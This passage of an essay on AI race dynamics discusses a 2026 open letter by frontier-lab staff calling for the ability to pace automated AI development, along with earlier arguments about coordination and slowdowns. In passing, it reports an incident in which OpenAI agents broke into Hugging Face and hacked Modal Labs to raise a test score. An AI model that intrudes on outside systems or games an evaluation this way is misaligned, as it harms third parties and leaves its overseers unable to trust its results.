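Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge or agree on common aims, which they summed up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." Agreements could also let teams take more precautions than they would at equilibrium. Legg's plan to fund several teams through one parent might have helped in the same way if the teams had cared less about which of them won.

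### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, many of the people building the most advanced AI published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might begin to improve faster than people could understand or control it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces most of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

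Nolan (2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By early August there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026), including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On the first evening, according to a count Mowshowitz quotes, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

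Muehlhauser had hoped in 2012 that persuading a few key researchers would delay AGI. Many key researchers now shared his worry but did not conclude that they should stop. The statement's signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the statement did not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories worked for rival companies with thousands of employees, so any who resigned would probably have delayed their own employer more than the field.

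The statement also weakens Wang's reply that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to get a better test score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. The break-in is the kind of evidence from real systems that Wang had wanted, though it does not show that AGI would be fatal.

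OpenAI's pause is a small exception to Hibbard's claim that nobody could slow AI. The statement otherwise supports his view, as well as Goertzel and Pitt's. Its signatories blamed competition for the difficulty of slowing down, and Goertzel and Pitt had predicted that the same pressure would keep countries from banning AGI once they saw its value.

Suppose a law made developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If an AGI that would end all death arrived 60 to 90 days later as a result, the earlier arithmetic implies that roughly 10 to 15 million people would die in the meantime. Among people now alive, the wait would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.13 to 0.19 percentage points. A reduction that small would be easy to achieve if researchers used the time to find and fix serious faults.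 If they lacked good tests, they might learn very little. Waiting before every new generation of models would also lengthen the total delay.

Companies might also try to agree on such a wait among themselves. Armstrong and colleagues recommended agreements and mergers between teams, but competition law restricts both because they can raise prices and reduce choice. A law that applied to every company would avoid part of this problem, since the companies would not need to make a deal. But American laws alone would not slow developers in China, and Goertzel and Pitt expected any national ban to fail for the same reason.
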